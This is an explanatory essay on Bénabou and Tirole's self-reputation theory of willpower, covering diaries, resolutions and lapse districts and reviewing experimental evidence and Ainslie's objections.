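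In this example, forgetting is better than compulsion only when confidence is at least 0.625, although Bénabou and Tirole say it is always better under the payoffs they assume. A forgetful writer with confidence of 0.5 takes the second day off even if they are strong-willed, because they have learned nothing about themselves. Their expected payoff is 3.4, compared with 4.25 under the compulsive rule, which at least reveals who is strong-willed.

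### Diaries and resolutions

People can also try to improve their memory, for example by keeping a diary. Ainslie reported that patients who record their impulsive behavior tend to do less of it. But someone who has just lapsed has an incentive to leave it out of the diary. Bénabou and Tirole show in Proposition 4 how a diary can still work.

Bénabou and Tirole return to the model in which every day is equally hard. In the evening, the writer can record that they persevered, record that they gave up, or leave the page blank. Writing takes some effort, so a writer who gave up has no reason to confess. A writer who persevered makes an entry because they want credit for it the next morning. A blank page therefore reveals a lapse.

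The writer could still make a false entry. Suppose the weak-willed type has a β of 2/3, the writer's confidence is 1/3, and other reminders reveal a lapse 80 percent of the time. The writer always checks the diary in the morning, and an entry takes 0.3 in effort, which feels like 0.45 to the weak-willed. An honest record of success raises a weak-willed writer's expected payoff the next day by 0.95. A false one works only in the 20 percent of cases with no other reminder, so it raises the payoff by 0.19. That is less than 0.45, so lying isn't worthwhile even if it takes no more effort than telling the truth.

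In this example, the diary raises the share of weak-willed writers who persevere on the first day from 37.5 to 50 percent. After a recorded success, the writer tries again 95 percent of the time. Without a diary, the figure is 62.5 percent after a day with no remembered lapse. The expected payoff over both days rises from 4.21 to 4.42 after subtracting the effort of writing.

However, Proposition 4 holds only under narrow conditions. Here, the burden of making an honest entry must be between 0.25 and 0.33. If it is greater, the weak-willed will not both persevere and record that they did. If writing were no burden at all, the diary would still increase perseverance on the first day, but the writer would try again less often on the second.

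Bénabou and Tirole treat a resolution as a rule of conduct, such as saving $500 a month, combined with a practice of checking whether one has kept it. Someone who avoids checking in effect keeps no record of their conduct. People often make resolutions at New Year, after a narrow escape or by solemn oath, which makes the resolutions more likely to come to mind later. Confession and self-help groups can serve a similar purpose. A priest can't stop anyone from drinking, but confession makes people think about what they did.

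For a person who can invent an excuse for anything, the best resolution may be never to look for one. If they later remember looking, they can take that as a sign that they had no real excuse.

### Lapse districts

Willpower matters in many activities, so a lapse in one can damage confidence in others. A dieter who eats cake may also doubt that they can finish a book. Bénabou and Tirole treat this link as an increase in the weight people give to their self-reputation, which strengthens both self-control and compulsion.

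Suppose the writer's reputation matters for three equally valuable future projects. A weak-willed writer with β = 0.5 then has up to 3 to lose, which is more than the shortfall of 2 on an ordinary day, so they may start to persevere. But a strong-willed writer could now feel compelled to work on days when persevering takes as much as 8.4 in effort for a gain of 4, compared with a limit of about 5.2 when only one project was at stake.

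People can contain the damage by setting aside what Ainslie called a lapse district, by analogy with the vice districts that some cities tolerate. A person might declare themselves hopeless at exercise so that skipping the gym does not undermine their confidence at work. In slides accompanying the paper, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people do this by reminding themselves that the activity is unusually hard for them. They can then blame their lapses on that difficulty and keep their faith in their willpower elsewhere.

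## Evidence for the mechanism and Ainslie's objection to it

In 2004, Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged that no study had directly examined whether self-reputation makes people keep their rules. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of the mechanism separately. Fear of a lapse can restrain people only if they remember their actions better than their cravings, judge their willpower by those actions and foresee that they will judge it this way. Losing confidence must also make them try less.

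### What people remember

Bénabou and Tirole rely on older research for the claim that cravings are hard to recall. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin found that people's moment-to-moment reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgments of the whole experience. Loewenstein and Schkade described similar errors about hunger, exhaustion and drug craving.

Cancer Research UK's *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008) describes a related error, in which smokers who are not craving a cigarette underestimate how strong their later cravings will be. This is a failure of prediction, but it also suggests poor memory, because regular smokers have felt many cravings and would be expected to predict them better if they remembered them well.

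People remember their actions with a bias much like the one in the model, where a person may forget a lapse but never a success. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) found from field data on gym attendance that people overestimated how often they had gone and were more likely to recall visits than absences. Those who most overestimated their past attendance also overestimated their future attendance more, and would pay less for something to motivate them to go.

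However, people in the model know that they forget lapses, so they trust a clean record less. If the gym-goers had fully allowed for their forgetfulness, they would not have overestimated their past attendance on average. People who don't allow for it can stay confident despite many lapses, so they have less reason to fear the next one.

Temptation itself may also distort memory. According to Virginia Tech's *Battling for Balance* (2017), the marketing researcher Frank May found that people with a chance to indulge may misremember their past behavior in a way that justifies a treat, and that impulsive people were more prone to this. PsyPost's *Distorting the past* reports that all participants gave similar calorie estimates when the researchers took away the M&Ms used to tempt them. In the model, the probability of recalling a lapse (λ) does not depend on whether a temptation is present.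 If temptation lowers λ, a personal rule weakens when the person most needs it.

### Learning from one's own choices

Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky as evidence that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they do. Participants held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain indicated a healthy heart kept the hand in longer, and those who believed it indicated an unhealthy one took it out sooner. Holding a hand in cold water doesn't make the heart healthier, so the participants seem to have been seeking good news about themselves. But this news was about their health, and none of their later efforts depended on it.

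*Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) came closer to Bénabou and Tirole's question. The researchers recruited 187 people and analyzed the choices of 168, leaving out those they had held to an advance commitment. On two work days about a week apart, participants could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious task, such as dragging sliders to target positions, for pay. Some days before each work day, they stated how many screens they would like to commit to and how likely they were to complete at least 20. Before the first work day, 70 percent wanted to commit to at least 20 screens, and on average participants put their chance of completing that many at 64 percent, but only 54 percent did so.

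Of the participants who completed at least 20 screens on the first day, 73 percent completed at least 20 on the second, compared with 9 percent of the others. The table shows how participants' forecasts for the second day changed. It covers the 152 people whose initial answers also indicated how much they expected to learn from the first day.

| Chance of completing at least 20 screens on the second day (%) | Fewer than 20 on the first day | At least 20 on the first day |
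|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the first day | 37 | 79 |
| Forecast they expected to make afterwards | 30 | 81 |
| Forecast they made afterwards | 18 | 84 |
| Forecast according to Bayes' rule | 13 | 85 |
| Share who did so | 7 | 75 |

Participants revised their forecasts by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and the differences were not statistically significant. They were still too optimistic, but only because they had started out that way. They also seem to have learned about their self-control in particular, because among people who wanted to do equal amounts of work, forecasts matched actual effort more closely after the first day than before it. Participants learned just as well when the second day's task was different. In the published version (2022), Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that such learning would eliminate the overoptimism in the long run.

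But participants had not expected to learn so much. After a poor first day, their forecasts fell by about 20 percentage points, while their initial answers implied a fall of about 8. The experiment therefore supports Bénabou and Tirole's account of how people learn from a lapse. But a person who doesn't foresee losing confidence has no reason to avoid it, so the fear of lapsing may be weaker than in their model.

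Ainslie cautioned in 2021 that the participants probably did not treat their stated intentions as resolutions, because nobody had told them to control themselves. A dieter who has made an explicit resolution may be more aware of what a lapse would reveal. The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, since participants made their second forecast only two days after working.

### Treating a choice as a precedent

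Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether people become more patient when they see a choice as one of a series. For each student in their experiment, they found two sums of money that produced a preference reversal. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were ten days further away. They then offered the immediate choice again under one of three conditions:

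| What the student learned | Share switching to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| The same choice would return four more times, and they could choose freely each time | 33% |
| The same, and the present choice was the best indication of all the later ones | 46% |
| The present choice would settle all five | 84% |

The increase from 33 to 46 percent was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

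The 84 percent figure shows that people choose more patiently when they commit to a whole series. It does not show that they fear setting a precedent, because these students had no later choices to influence. Ainslie and Monterosso found the same effect in rats, which were presumably not protecting their self-reputation. The rats chose a larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice applied to three trials.

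Recent research on choice bundling also uses single choices with repeated consequences. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) had 252 people make choices that each determined one, three or nine rewards. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) extended the method to losses with 302 smokers in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*. Such experiments help measure how people discount a series of outcomes, but they don't test whether one free choice affects the next.

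Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, did include free choices. They offered 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers four choices between sums of money, two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient when they had to make all four choices at once, or when the researchers suggested that their first choice was the best indication of how they would make the rest. Non-smokers did not, perhaps because they already thought of their choices as a series. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 30 smokers were divided among the conditions. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports positive results in three of four bundling experiments.

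The 33 percent of Kirby and Guastello's students who switched without any suggestion are the best evidence for a precedent effect. But the students may have switched for reasons other than self-reputation, either because they were striking Ainslie's bargain with their later selves or because the mention of later choices drew their attention to the total sums. In the condition with a suggestion, some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Neither experiment measured whether a choice changed participants' confidence in their willpower, and neither varied how well participants would remember the choice, although in the model a lapse does damage only if it is remembered.

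The prospect of another choice can also make people less restrained. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free movie rental. When students expected only one rental, 57.5 percent chose a lowbrow movie over a highbrow one, compared with 80 percent when they expected another rental a week later. Khan and Dhar explain that people optimistically expect to choose the virtuous option next time, so they feel less guilty about indulging now. A dieter who says "just this once" reasons the same way. This fits Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's finding that people underestimate how much their present behavior reveals about their future behavior.

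Khan and Dhar attribute to Bénabou and Tirole, among others, the view that seeing choices as a series strengthens self-control, and they present their results as a challenge to it. They accept that people may naturally see a choice as predictive of later ones when it involves an addiction or a habit. Choosing a silly movie also doesn't break a resolution. The theory can accommodate the result if seeing choices as a series restrains only people who expect to repeat today's choice, but that condition makes the theory less general.

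### After a lapse

People who give in after a period of abstinence often suddenly lose faith in their ability to resist the next temptation. Psychologists call this the abstinence violation effect and have reported it in alcoholics, smokers, dieters and binge eaters. In a 1977 study by Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso, participants' craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself, although many recovering alcoholics attribute the effect to the chemical action of the first drink. This finding fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory better than one in which past consumption physically increases the desire for more.

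It is harder to show that lost confidence causes the relapse. In the model, weak-willed people are more likely both to lapse and to give up later, so the two would often occur together even if confidence had no effect. The 73 and 9 percent in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment have the same problem. They point out that such a correlation could come from a lasting trait, from an event that affected both work days, or from habit. Some relapses may not involve self-judgment. A dieter who has exceeded the day's calorie limit may keep eating because the day is spoiled, without thinking any less of their willpower.

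### Cause or indication

The cold-water experiment raises a puzzle about personal rules. Keeping a hand in the water may be a sign of a healthy heart, but it does not make the heart healthy. If refusing cake were only a sign that a dieter would refuse it tomorrow, refusing it to get that sign would be just as futile.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec offer one solution in their theory of self-signaling. People care what kind of person they are but do not fully know their own tastes. Someone may give to charity partly for the pleasure of discovering that they are generous, even if the discovery changes nothing later. Their formal model divides the mind into two parts that exist at the same time, such as an ego and a superego, and one part knows something that the other has to infer from the person's actions.

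In Bénabou and Tirole's model, persevering gives the writer good news about their β without changing it. The news changes what the writer believes the next morning, and so whether they try again. The writer therefore has an ordinary reason to care about the choice, because it causes later restraint.

The two theories differ on Monterosso's problem. Once the angel has fixed the smoker's future, her later beliefs cannot affect how much she smokes, so Bénabou and Tirole's theory gives her no reason to refuse the cigarette. Bodner and Prelec's might still give her one, because she could enjoy learning that she is able to refuse. If some people would refuse even then, Ainslie's example is less decisive than he supposes.

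The bundling experiments do not distinguish between two possible motives for patience. Kirby and Guastello told some students that their present choice was the best "indication" of their later ones. A student who became more patient may have wanted a sign that they would choose well later, or may have believed that choosing well now would make it easier to do so again.

### Ainslie's "roundabout route"

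Ainslie agrees with most of Bénabou and Tirole's conclusions but objects to their reasoning. He traces its difficulties to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person who knew how strong a coming temptation would be could allow for it in advance, so the theory has to assume that people do not know. Since experience would soon teach them, the theory must also assume that they forget. Ainslie calls this a "roundabout route" to recursive self-prediction. With hyperbolic discounting, he argues, a series of distant rewards keeps enough value to outweigh a single temptation, so people who are unsure of their future behavior have reason to treat the present choice as a test case without either assumption.

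The bundling results do not show which discounting formula is right. Suppose someone has a β of 0.7 and otherwise discounts very little over a few weeks. They would take $10 today over $13 in six days, because the $13 is worth only $9.10 to them now. If they had to make five such choices at once, they would value the larger sums at $45.50 and the smaller ones at $38, so they would wait. This quasi-hyperbolic discounter behaves like most of Kirby and Guastello's students.

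Bénabou and Tirole also have a good reply to the objection that forgetting is unnecessary. Hyperbolic discounting explains why a series of rewards is worth protecting, but not why one choice should reveal anything about the next. Forgetting past cravings explains why people remain uncertain enough about themselves to learn from their actions.

Ainslie could answer that there is no settled fact for the person to know. Under recursive self-prediction, a dieter may know how strong their cravings are and still not know whether their diet will last. This view is coherent, but it brings back the problem of renegotiation. If a lapse reveals nothing lasting about the dieter, it is unclear why they can't restore their confidence the next morning by starting again.

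The two explanations are also compatible. A person could discount hyperbolically and be unsure how steeply they do so.

Ainslie also argues that recursive self-prediction makes it impossible in principle to deduce a person's choice from their prior incentives, because the choice also depends on how they interpret it. He compares individuals to water molecules, which move chaotically even though water reliably flows downhill. Bénabou and Tirole's model, by contrast, yields more definite, testable predictions, for example that easy excuses make strong-willed people more rigid and weak-willed people more lax. But when the difficulty of resisting temptation varies, the model can have several equilibria that differ in how people interpret their lapses, which is close to Ainslie's point.

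Ainslie also points out that restraint can become easy. Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining on that day takes little effort. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, confidence gives people more reason to endure a craving but does not weaken it. Their theory can therefore explain why someone keeps such a rule, but not why keeping it becomes easy.

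Ainslie nonetheless judged in 2021 that Bénabou and Tirole had given the most complete account of recursive self-prediction in economic terms, short of adopting his model outright.

### Refusing to reconsider

Some philosophers explain willpower without self-prediction. In Michael Bratman's early account, a person who has made a sensible plan keeps to it by not reconsidering it when temptation arrives. In Richard Holton's version, as Ainslie describes it, people learn which lines of thought lead to giving in and turn away from them early. A dieter who never asks whether tonight could be an exception doesn't need to worry about what eating the cake would reveal about her.

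Ainslie replies that people often do reconsider a resolution and keep it anyway, or first resolve to resist when the temptation is already in front of them. He quotes William James's description of someone who holds both alternatives "steadily" in view and feels what they are giving up. Kirby and Guastello's students chose in much this way. They had no earlier plan to protect and saw both sums, yet a third of them switched to the larger one. Ainslie also doubts that people can keep their attention off a temptation for long, since a drinking binge may become attractive days before it is possible. In Bratman's later work, people can reconsider a resolution, but the fear of regret restrains them.

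Refusing to reconsider does not explain what stops a tempted person from reconsidering. Bénabou and Tirole would answer that this refusal is itself a personal rule, like the resolution never to look for an excuse, and that self-reputation enforces it.
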